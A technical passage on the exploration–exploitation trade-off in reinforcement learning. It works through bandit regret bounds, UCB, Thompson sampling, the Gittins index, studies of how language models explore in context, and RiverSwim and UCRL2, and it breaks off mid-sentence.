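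The bound rises as the gap shrinks, but a learner can't lose more than $T\Delta$, so very small gaps cause little loss. The hardest problems have gaps of about $\sqrt{K/T}$, or 0.014 for two options and 10,000 rounds. Even if the learner tries each option 5,000 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.02, so the learner can't reliably tell which option is better. Over $T$ rounds, a gap of $\sqrt{K/T}$ adds up to a loss of order $T \times \sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$. Every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$ on some bandit, and good algorithms never do worse than this order.

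By this measure, playing four times as many rounds doubles the total loss but halves the loss per round, so a bandit learner's average loss becomes negligible with enough rounds. A learner that knows $T$ but not the gap and fixes its number of trials in advance does worse, with worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

### Exploring first and then committing

Many companies separate exploration from exploitation by showing two versions of a website to equal shares of visitors for a while and then keeping the one that did better. Garivier and colleagues asked how much this separation reduces total reward when there are two options with normally distributed rewards.

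Instead of fixing the number of trials in advance, a learner can do better by stopping them once the evidence is clear. If it knows the gap is 0.2 and there are 10,000 rounds, it can alternate between the options until one is ahead by 30 in total reward, and then stay with that one. This typically takes about 150 trials of each option. The probability of a wrong choice is about 1 in 400, and the total regret is about 35, compared with 73 for the best fixed plan.

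The best plan of all mixes the two activities to the end, so that the learner can change its mind in any round. In the long run, regret grows at the following multiples of $\log(T)/\Delta$:

| | Fixed number of trials, then commit | Explore until the evidence is clear, then commit | Choose afresh in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no suitable number exists | 4 | 2 |

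Having to commit thus doubles the regret, whether or not the learner knows the gap. When the gap is unknown, the extra regret comes from uncertainty about both options. A learner that chooses afresh in every round takes the better option nearly all the time, so it knows that option's average very precisely. It would misjudge which option is better only if its estimate of the worse option's average were off by the whole gap. A learner that explores both options equally is unsure of both averages, and can make the same mistake if each estimate is off by half the gap. Two errors of half the gap are more likely than one error of the whole gap, so this learner needs twice as many trials of the worse option.

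Garivier and colleagues checked this with 400,000 simulated runs of a problem with a gap of 0.2. Regret grew at about the predicted rates, and the methods came out in the predicted order except on short problems. The method that explores until the evidence is clear, without knowing the gap, did very well until $T\Delta^2$ was much larger than 10, which for this gap means well over 250 rounds. HeartSteps makes at most 450 decisions per person, so a factor of two in the limit may be of little use to its designers.

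The result also depends on what counts as exploring. Garivier and colleagues require the learner to try both options equally often until it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their lower bounds and explains that they need this rule because a fully adaptive algorithm that never commits would otherwise count as one long exploration phase. The penalty can disappear if the learner explores in two stages. *Double Explore-then-Commit* describes an algorithm that does this and lowers the multiple for an unknown gap from 4 to 2, the best possible. The algorithm also adapts easily to settings where the learner can change its behaviour only between batches of data, so a company that can update its website only a few times doesn't have to accept twice the regret.

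### Earning well and choosing well

Regret counts the losses during learning, whereas simple regret counts only the expected shortfall of the option the learner recommends at the end. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients who need to get better, so every wrong treatment counts. A cosmetics company comparing formulas for a skin cream cares about the one it eventually sells, and the test results of the others don't matter.

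Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner can't do as well as possible on both measures. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its regret after $n$ rounds is at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$ on every problem where rewards are 0 or 1. Take any three or more options with different probabilities of paying out, none of them equal to 1. Then the options can come in an order for which the expected simple regret $r_n$ satisfies

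$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and $D$ is a constant that depends on the options. The lower the guaranteed regret, the higher this floor. For the best possible growth of regret, $\varepsilon(n) = \log n$, the floor is proportional to $n^{-D}$. A learner that simply tries all options equally often does far better by this measure, with a simple regret that falls exponentially in $n$.

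The proof uses runs in which the best option, by chance, never gives a reward. An algorithm with low regret must soon treat such an option as bad and try it only about $\log n$ times in $n$ rounds. Suppose the option actually gives a reward with probability 0.7. For 100 rounds, $\log n$ is about 4.6, and the probability of getting no reward in that many tries is about 0.4%. A learner that divided the 100 rounds equally among three options would try this one 33 times, and the probability of getting no reward in 33 tries is less than one in $10^{17}$. The low-regret learner is much more likely to be wrong about an option that looks bad because it tries that option so few times.

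A learner with low regret can still make a good final choice. As with policies in episodic problems, it can recommend its choice from a random past round, and its expected simple regret then equals its average regret per round. With logarithmic regret, this average is about $\log(n)/n$, which is small but still much larger than an exponentially falling error.

The theorem matters most when $n$ is large. For small or moderate $n$, Bubeck and colleagues found that algorithms designed for low regret can also make better final recommendations than equal exploration. Equal exploration wastes trials when there are many options, because it tries clearly inferior options as often as close contenders. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes an alternative, Successive Rejects, which runs in $K-1$ phases and drops one option after each. Its final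 choice is close to the best possible.

### Free practice

If rewards during learning don't count, the learner only has to find the best use of its time. One example is a Go program that simulates continuations before each move. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one and loses no games. Bubeck and colleagues say this example led them to study simple regret. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent with a generative model doesn't need to explore.

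Such a learner still has to decide which options to examine, because its computing time is limited. But it can examine a bad-looking option as often as necessary without losing reward, so earning reward no longer conflicts with learning.

### Seeing what the other option would have paid

A small investor who buys one of two shares each morning can look up both prices in the evening. The investor learns as much about the share they didn't buy as about the one they did, so they never have a reason to buy the share that looks worse.

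With this kind of feedback, greedy choice works very well in the noisy example with a gap of 0.2. After $t$ rounds the learner has seen $t$ rewards from each option, and the probability that the worse option has the higher average is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{t/2})$. The expected losses over all rounds add up to about $1/\Delta$, or 5, however long the learner continues. If the learner saw only the rewards of the options it took, its regret would grow without limit.

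A learner that always picks the option that looks best can settle on a worse one, even if each choice gives it some information about the others. Suppose a shop sells $10 - p$ items a day on average at price $p$. Its best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. The shopkeeper knows that demand falls in a straight line, so sales at one price reveal something about sales at every other. But suppose early, noisy sales lead the shopkeeper to estimate demand as $12 - 1.5p$. The best price for that line is 4, where the estimate predicts 6 sales a day. The shop does sell 6 a day on average at that price, so the shopkeeper sees nothing wrong and goes on earning 24 a day instead of 25. Researchers call this an uninformative price. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) reports that earlier work proved greedy pricing has a positive probability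 of settling on one.

### When circumstances do the exploring

Most systems that serve people have some information about each person before they act. In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a list of facts $X_t$, called the context, before each choice, and the best option may depend on it. HeartSteps would be a contextual bandit if its prompts had no effect on a person's later state. According to Gazi and colleagues, exploring on people can harm them, burden them or lead them to stop using the system. Bastani and colleagues write that a doctor who gives a patient anything but the treatment that looks best may be acting unethically, so they asked when a greedy learner can do without exploration.

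In their model, the average reward of option $i$ is $X_t^\top \beta_i$, a weighted sum of the facts in the context, with unknown weights $\beta_i$. In the simplest case, there are two options, A and B, and two equally common types of visitor, with $X_t = 1$ and $X_t = -1$. Under this model, if A looks better for one type, B must look better for the other. Whatever the learner currently believes, it gives A to about half the visitors and B to the rest, so it keeps collecting data on both without ever having to give a visitor the option that looks worse.

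The general condition is covariate diversity. There must be a number $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\, \mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Let $u$ be the difference between the learner's current estimates of the two options' weights. The contexts with $X^\top u \ge 0$ are then the ones in which the first option looks at least as good. The condition guarantees that such contexts come up regularly. It also makes them varied enough to reveal every weight, since many visits from nearly identical people would leave some weights uncertain.

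Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options, greedy choice has regret of order $\log T$ under covariate diversity and some standard technical assumptions. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate. However, the constant can be large because the bound grows with $1/\lambda_0^2$, so halving the diversity measure $\lambda_0$ quadruples the bound.

Covariate diversity fails in some ordinary cases. It rules out an intercept, the part of an option's reward that is the same in every context. With an intercept, an option can look worse for everybody, and a greedy learner will then stop trying it. A health prompt could easily have one, since it might help or annoy most people whatever their circumstances. The guarantee also doesn't extend to three or more options. The greedy learner may still succeed in these cases, and the odds improve with less noise, fewer options, larger gaps between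 them and more initial trials. But it fails with some positive probability, so its average regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Greedy choice does better on data from real applications than these exceptions suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti and others on 524 public datasets from fields including medicine and language. A greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. This is good evidence that contexts are often varied enough in practice, but a designer can't use it to predict whether a new application will be one of the exceptions.

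Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedily and checks whether each option is receiving enough varied data. If the smallest eigenvalue of any option's data matrix falls below $\lambda_0 t/4$ after an initial period, it switches to an algorithm that explores deliberately. This keeps regret at order $\log T$ even without covariate diversity, and with any number of options. With two options and enough diversity, Greedy-First will very probably never explore. If one option is worse for everybody, it always switches eventually, because it has to try that option again to distinguish a bad option from a good one that had an unlucky start.

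## How an agent can weigh information against reward

Greedy-First detects when a learner needs to explore, but it doesn't calculate the value of a particular trial. In principle, an agent can calculate this value exactly if it treats its own uncertainty as part of the state and plans for both the reward from each action and the action's effect on that uncertainty.

### Three rounds or four

Suppose one option pays exactly 0.6 every round. A second option pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts out considering every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule gives an expected success rate of

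$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

With three rounds left, taking the known option throughout earns 1.8. Trying the unknown option first earns 0.5 on average in that round. If the trial fails, the agent should go back to the known option and collect 1.2 over the last two rounds. If it succeeds, the agent should try again. A second success, with probability 2/3, raises the expected rate to 3/4, so the agent stays. A failure lowers it to 1/2, so the agent returns to the known option. Two rounds after a success are therefore worth

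$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.6 = 1.367,$$

and trying the unknown option first is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.367 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.783$, slightly less than 1.8.

With four rounds left, the three rounds after a failure are worth 1.8, and the same calculation gives 2.067 for the three rounds after a success. Trying the unknown option first is then worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2.067 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 2.433$. The known option gives 2.4, so exploring is now the better choice.

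In both cases the agent gives up 0.1 in expected reward on the first trial, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. The information has value only if the trial succeeds, because after a failure the agent does what it would have done anyway. A success adds 0.167 to the expected remaining total if two rounds are left after the trial, and 0.267 if three are left. The trial succeeds half the time, so the expected gain is 0.083 or 0.133, which exceeds the loss of 0.1 only when three rounds are left.

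If the agent could run the trial in a sandbox, it would be worth running even with one live round left. Half the time the agent would find an option with an expected reward of 2/3, and the average reward for that round would rise from 0.6 to 0.633.

The best plan can still end on the worse option. If the true success rate is 0.9, the first trial fails one time in ten, and the agent then takes the 0.6 option for the remaining three rounds. A second trial would lose more reward on average than it gained.

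### Planning over beliefs

The same calculation works, in theory, for any MDP with unknown dynamics. The agent's situation becomes a pair $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is its belief about the dynamics. This larger problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its Bellman equation is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p_b(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V(s',b')\big].$$

Here $p_b$ is the transition probability averaged over everything the agent considers possible, and $b'$ is its belief after seeing the transition to $s'$. For the cleaning robot, $b$ could be a count of how often a low battery has lasted through another room and how often it hasn't. Cleaning on a low battery changes the reward, the battery level and the count.

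Information has value because a better belief $b'$ leads to better choices later. $V(s',b')$ already includes the value of those choices, so the equation needs no separate term for exploration. Although the agent doesn't know the dynamics of its environment, its prior gives it the dynamics of a larger problem whose state includes its belief, since Bayes' rule determines how every observation would change that belief. The agent can therefore treat learning as planning in this larger problem. The resulting policy is the best possible on average over the prior, so its quality depends on how good the prior is.

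Control engineers reached the same idea separately. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, described it in 1960 as dual control, because a control signal both steers a system and probes it. Suppose a heater set to $u$ raises the temperature by $\theta u$, plus some noise, and the controller wants a rise of $y$. It estimates the unknown strength $\theta$ as $\hat\theta$, with variance $P$. The setting with the smallest expected squared error in the next reading is

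$$u = \frac{\hat\theta\, y}{\hat\theta^2 + P}.$$

If $\hat\theta$ is 1 and the controller is certain of it, $u = y$. With the same estimate but $P = 4$, $u$ is only $y/5$. A reading gives information about $\theta$ in proportion to $u^2$, so the uncertain controller learns 25 times less from each one. A controller that looks only one step ahead can therefore keep $u$ small for a long time, which engineers call turn-off. A dual controller plans further ahead and will accept a larger error now to find out how strong the heater is.

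### The Gittins index

Exact planning is rarely feasible because there are so many possible beliefs. With two options that pay 0 or 1, there are 176,851 possible records of successes and failures after 100 rounds, which a computer can handle easily. With ten options there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Gazi and colleagues note that using the entire history as the state always makes a problem Markov, but that this state may be too large to use in practice.

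For some bandits there is an exact shortcut, which John Gittins developed in the 1970s. Take one option by itself and compare it with a guaranteed payment per round. The agent may start on the option and switch to the payment whenever it likes. The option's Gittins index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between starting on the option and taking the payment from the beginning:

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

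where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop. An agent that always takes the option with the highest index earns the highest possible expected discounted total. Ten options then require ten small calculations and not one over all their combined records.

For the unknown option with a uniform prior, one simple stopping rule is to continue until the first failure. The probability of $t$ successes in a row is $1/(t+1)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the ratio is

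$$\frac{\sum_t \gamma^t/(t+2)}{\sum_t \gamma^t/(t+1)} = \frac{1.73}{2.56} = 0.677.$$

The best rule, which tolerates a failure after a good run, raises this to 0.703. An agent with this discount factor should therefore prefer an untested option with an expected payoff of 0.5 to one that certainly pays 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the index is 0.870, because the agent has more time to benefit from a good discovery.

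The theorem requires that the options be independent, that the agent take exactly one per round, that an option stay unchanged while the agent isn't taking it, and that rewards be discounted by a constant factor forever. HeartSteps fails the third condition, because people who are tired of prompts may recover when the prompts stop. The theorem also doesn't apply if switching between options is penalized, and it generally doesn't apply if there is a fixed final round.

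### Optimism

Most practical methods don't calculate the value of information at all. A common substitute is optimism: the agent scores each option by the highest average reward that is still plausible for it, and takes the option with the highest score. Chen and colleagues give the following version of this rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, for rewards with a standard deviation of 1:

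$$\text{score}_i = \bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(T^2/\delta)}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $T$ is the total number of rounds and $\delta$ controls how cautious the bounds are. Untried options count as infinitely good, so the agent begins by trying each one once.

With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, suppose option A has averaged 0.7 over 400 trials and option B 0.5 over 100. Their bonuses are 0.32 and 0.64, so B has the higher score, 1.14 against 1.02, and the agent chooses B. If B is worse, further trials shrink its bonus and the agent returns to A. Unlike a greedy learner, UCB always returns to a neglected option, because that option keeps its large bonus while the other options' bonuses shrink.

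The proof is short. With high probability, every true average lies within one bonus of the observed average. The score of a bad option is then at most its true average plus two bonuses, and the score of the best option is at least its own true average. Once two bonuses are smaller than the gap $\Delta_i$, the agent no longer takes the bad option. This happens when

$$N_i > \frac{8\log(T^2/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

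Multiplying the number of bad choices by their cost gives a bound on regret. For gaps of at most 1, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le 10\log\!\left(\frac{T^2}{\delta}\right)\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_T] \le 8\sqrt{KT\log\!\left(\frac{T^2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The first bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds for fixed $\delta$, as the Lai–Robbins limit does. The second holds for gaps of any size and is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible bound.

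The guarantee is loose. For a gap of 0.2, it allows up to 4,145 trials of the worse option in 10,000 rounds. The two scores become equal after about 585 trials of that option, for a loss of about 117. The best fixed plan lost 73, but choosing that plan requires knowing the gap.

Optimism does not account for whether the agent has time left to use what it learns. In the three-round example, UCB tries the unknown option first although the known one is worth more, and it would do the same with one round left. An app using UCB with 1,000 possible messages and 450 decisions would never send the same message twice.

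### Thompson sampling

William R. Thompson proposed another approach in 1933, for choosing between medical treatments. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. In every round it draws one rate at random from each distribution, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a uniform prior, an option's distribution after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is $\mathrm{Beta}(s+1, f+1)$.

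In the earlier example, a first draw for the unknown option exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the agent tries it 40% of the time. That share rises to 64% after one success, and falls to 16% after one failure or 0.4% after five straight failures. In general, the agent takes each option with the probability it currently assigns to that option being the best, so exploration fades as evidence accumulates.

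*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) states that Thompson sampling has regret bounds similar to UCB's and often performs better in practice. Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved in 2012 that it reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for rewards of 0 or 1. Because its choices are random, Thompson sampling also works well when results are delayed. If an app must choose for a thousand people before seeing any response, Thompson sampling will spread the trials over several options, while plain UCB would give everyone the same one.

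Thompson sampling also ignores the number of remaining rounds. It still tries the unknown option 40% of the time in the last round, when the information is useless. It also depends on its prior. If the agent starts with a $\mathrm{Beta}(1, 99)$ distribution, which has a mean of 1%, the probability that a draw exceeds 0.6 is about $4 \times 10^{-40}$. The agent will almost certainly never try the option, so if the prior is wrong, it won't find out.

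An agent can also fail because its model leaves out something important. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) considers Thompson sampling for choosing which of several language models answers each query, and notes that the basic method pools all queries. Suppose model A answers 90% of mathematics questions and 40% of legal questions correctly, model B answers 60% of both correctly, and the two kinds are equally common. The agent learns that A is right 65% of the time overall and sends it every question. Sending the legal questions to B would raise overall accuracy to 75%.

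Optimism and Thompson sampling never choose an option that can't be the best, even if it would reveal which option is. Suppose exactly one of 100 doors hides a prize of 1 per round, and a guide will say which door it is in exchange for one round without a prize. Searching door by door takes 49.5 failures on average, while asking the guide takes one. Both methods still open doors, because asking the guide never gives the highest reward, wherever the prize is. An agent that plans over beliefs would ask the guide whenever enough rounds remain. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy designed information-directed sampling for problems like this one. It compares each action's expected loss with how much the action would reveal about which option is best.

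### Exploring at random

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an option at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest average reward so far. Unlike a purely greedy learner, it keeps collecting data on every option and eventually corrects its mistakes.

However, the agent keeps losing reward because it never stops choosing at random. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the worse option in at least about 5% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the random choices alone lose about 100 in reward, which is similar to UCB's loss. Over a million rounds, they lose 10,000, while UCB loses only about 280. Reducing $\varepsilon$ over time can make the loss grow only logarithmically, but the right schedule depends on the gap, which the agent doesn't know.

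Random exploration also doesn't use what the agent has learned, so an option that has failed a thousand times gets as many random trials as one that is nearly tied for first place. And random exploration almost never produces a long sequence of particular actions, such as the code of the 20-step lock.

### Language models exploring from context

A large language model can act as a bandit agent without any of these algorithms. The prompt describes the options and lists the results so far, and the model chooses the next option. Its weights don't change, so any learning happens in context, from the text in the prompt. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some models can do this well when the problem is small and plainly described. Models often explore poorly in larger problems.

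Early language models explored poorly even in small problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after the early rounds, much as a greedy learner would. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt included a hint to explore, instructions to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average reward in place of the raw history. The same set-up failed with the raw history instead of the table.

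Part of the trouble was apparently reading the data. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploitation alone by giving models a raw history for five options and asking which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, but GPT-5-mini was right every time. In contextual bandits, however, ordinary linear regression did better than GPT-5.2, even on a text-based task where rewards were not linear.

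When a model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, it can match a standard algorithm. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with rewards of 75, 50 and 25, labelled with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is no regret and 1 is the worst possible, the same as UCB. The rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The test therefore measures mainly whether a model will try all the options, and much less whether it can judge when noisy evidence is sufficient.

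Meaningful labels changed the results. When Austin and colleagues labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest" in a clothing-recommendation task, Qwen3-32B's regret rose to 0.90 and OLMo-3.1 32B's to 1.00, meaning OLMo chose the worst option every time. Gemini's rose only to 0.22, but it reached 0.56 when the misleading labels drew on knowledge about clothes and climate. With truthful labels, Qwen and OLMo often had near-zero regret, far better than UCB. The labels work like the prior in Thompson sampling, because a good one reduces the number of trials needed and a confident wrong one prevents the trials that would correct it. Each condition was run only ten times, but the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

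Qwen and OLMo also explored much more after a negative reward than after a positive one, even though adding a constant to every reward can change the signs without changing the problem. Warning the models about misleading labels usually helped when the labels were misleading and hurt when they were truthful.

Longer reasoning helps language models interpret evidence more than it helps them choose what evidence to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two effects using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player must identify the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses. The presses earn nothing, so exploring sacrifices no reward. The game is small enough for exact planning over beliefs, which wins 67.8% of the time on average. People won about 61% of the time,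 and the best language models did about as well. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did.

Weighing information against reward is harder when the options' payoffs change over time, because an average of past rewards gradually becomes useless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that language models with reasoning switched on explored uncertain options about as much as people did in a ten-round game with two stable options. In a 300-round game with four options whose payoffs drifted, the models explored less effectively than people.

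In larger searches, many models commit too early. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a tree in which some branches start well but level off, while others start badly but lead to the best rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 outside its reasoning mode found 58% of the maximum reward, while a few lines of code that chose branches at random, with a bias towards promising ones, found 94%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, although it provably can't improve on an optimal single run. Starting again presumably helps because it frees the model from its first commitment. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports a similar pattern on long interactive tasks, where 38 of 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview involved settling on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives.

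Newer models can also err in the opposite direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory campaign with 60 noisy measurements and 160,000 candidate proteins. At each step the agent could measure a new candidate or re-test an old one, and only the true quality of its final pick counted. The baseline was a simple rule that re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and otherwise tries variants of it. The results below are for an artificial set of candidates, in which the best possible pick has a true quality of 8.76.

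| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True quality of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose a winner because of one lucky reading. The three models that re-tested most judged the candidates they tested almost perfectly, but they tested too few. The simple rule had some advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. On data from one real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.36 against the rule's 6.09, though that lead is uncertain.

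The models that re-tested heavily seem to have done so because they lacked new candidates to try. Giving them a summary of their readings changed their behaviour by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. The candidates in this test were scrambled strings of letters, so general knowledge couldn't help a model suggest new ones. But Harris and Slivkins found that when options have meaning, such as films to recommend or titles for a paper, models can produce good shortlists from a space far too large to search. A standard bandit algorithm could then divide the trials among the shortlisted options.

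A designer can also have the language model carry out an exploration algorithm. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites evidence that doing this with posterior sampling, a relative of Thompson sampling for MDPs, can work substantially better than relying on a prompt to make the model explore. A designer can also train the model on bandit problems. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), earlier studies found that both imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning improved exploration on problems like those in training, and that imitation did so more consistently.

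## What unknown dynamics add when actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, the agent can try any option at any time. In an MDP, an action also moves the agent to a new state, so it may have to take many steps, and give up reward along the way, to reach what it most needs to learn about. Mistakes also spread further because a plan depends on many transitions, and an error about one of them can change what the agent does in every state that leads to it.

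### Swimming upstream

A standard example is RiverSwim, in which an agent starts at the downstream end of a row of six places along a river. In the version that *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes, swimming downstream always works. Swimming upstream moves the agent one place up with probability 35% and one place back with probability 5%. Otherwise it stays where it is. Swimming downstream at the starting place earns a reward of 0.005, and the agent can earn a reward of 1 at the upstream end.

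An agent that keeps swimming upstream reaches the top in about 16 steps on average. It gives up about 0.08 in small rewards on the way, and collecting the large reward just once earns about twelve times that. But the agent has to find out that the large reward exists, and its first few steps upstream give it no reward and no information about the top.

Random exploration is very slow here. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss needs about 1,000 steps to reach the top for the first time. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs about 520 million once its estimates favour swimming downstream everywhere, because it undoes nearly every random stroke upstream on its next move. If the river has 20 places, the persistent swimmer needs about 63 steps and the epsilon-greedy agent about $10^{33}$.

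Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call such random deviations dithering. They also describe myopic exploration, which is more careful because the agent tries an uncertain action only if that action will itself reveal something useful. Myopic exploration can still take exponentially long, or fail altogether. Deep exploration does work. In deep exploration, the agent accepts a series of losses because it expects to learn something at the end.

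*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses a chain of seven states to argue that an agent has to plan for information in the same way as it plans for reward. The agent starts in the middle, can take three steps, and already knows where each action leads. The left end has a small known reward, and the right end has an unknown one. The first two steps to the right give no reward and no information, so an agent that looks for information only one step ahead has no reason to take them.

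They tested the idea on longer chains with variants of DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action with a neural network. Bootstrapped DQN keeps several estimates that differ in unfamiliar states. It picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. A second variant, closer to Thompson sampling for bandits, picks a new estimate at every step. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well as the chains grew. On a chain of 30 states, any method without deep exploration would need more than 524,000 episodes on average to meet the test's standard for success.

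The agent has to use one estimate for the whole episode, because switching partway wastes the steps it has already taken. Suppose half of its estimates favour going right all the way along a 20-step chain and half favour going left. An agent that picks an estimate at random once per episode reaches the right end half the time, while one that picks again at every step gets there about once in a million episodes.

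Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games, small rewards always lie on the way to large ones, which may be why dithering does well there. Bootstrapped DQN still reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average. RiverSwim is hard because its small reward draws the agent away from the large one. In a shortened version of RiverSwim, a language-model agent called Reflexion settled for the small reward of 0.005 after some failed attempts to swim upstream.

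The river also shows how an error about one place can mislead an agent at others, whereas an unlucky start in a bandit makes only one option look worse than it is. With probability 27%, an agent's first three upstream strokes from the third place all fail to move it up. If the agent treats these results as the true odds, it will conclude that it can't get past the third place. Swimming upstream then looks pointless from the first and second places as well, so the agent goes back down and never collects the data that would correct its model.

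### The diameter

To say how much harder such environments are, one needs a measure of how far apart states can be. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter for this purpose:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[T(s' \mid \pi, s)\big],$$

where $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to reach $s'$ from $s$. For every pair of states, one finds the policy that makes the trip fastest on average, and $D$ is the time for the slowest of these trips. In the river, the trip from bottom to top takes about 16 steps and the trip back takes 5, so $D$ is about 16.

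The policy may differ from trip to trip, which greatly affects the diameter. *Loop Estimator for Discounted Values in Markov Reward Processes* (2020) gives figures for a version of the river in which the trip upstream takes about 22 steps. An agent there that always swims upstream would need up to about 752 steps on average for the current to carry it to the bottom. That figure doesn't affect the diameter, because an agent trying to reach the bottom can swim downstream.

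The diameter limits how much a single exploratory action can cost. A bandit learner that tries a bad option loses the gap once and can choose again immediately. In an MDP, the same experiment may take the agent to a poor part of the environment, and getting back may take up to $D$ steps. (If some state offers no way back, $D$ is infinite, which is the subject of the next section.)

When $D$ is finite, the best long-run average reward, $\rho^*$, is the same from every starting state. Jaksch and colleagues therefore define regret over $T$ steps as

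$$T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

There are no resets.

### UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues designed an algorithm, UCRL2, that applies the optimism of UCB to whole environments. It works in phases, and at the start of each it makes a new plan. The algorithm first works out, for every state and action, the average reward so far and how often each next state followed. It then forms the set of all MDPs that are compatible with these records. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ $N(s,a)$ times by step $t$, an MDP with transition probabilities $\tilde p$ stays in the set as long as

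$$\sum_{s'} \big|\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat p$ are the observed frequencies and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. A similar condition applies to the rewards.

Next, the algorithm looks for the MDP in this set that offers the highest average reward, together with the best policy for it. That sounds like a huge search, but a small change to ordinary planning is enough. The planner repeatedly updates the value $u(s)$ of each state:

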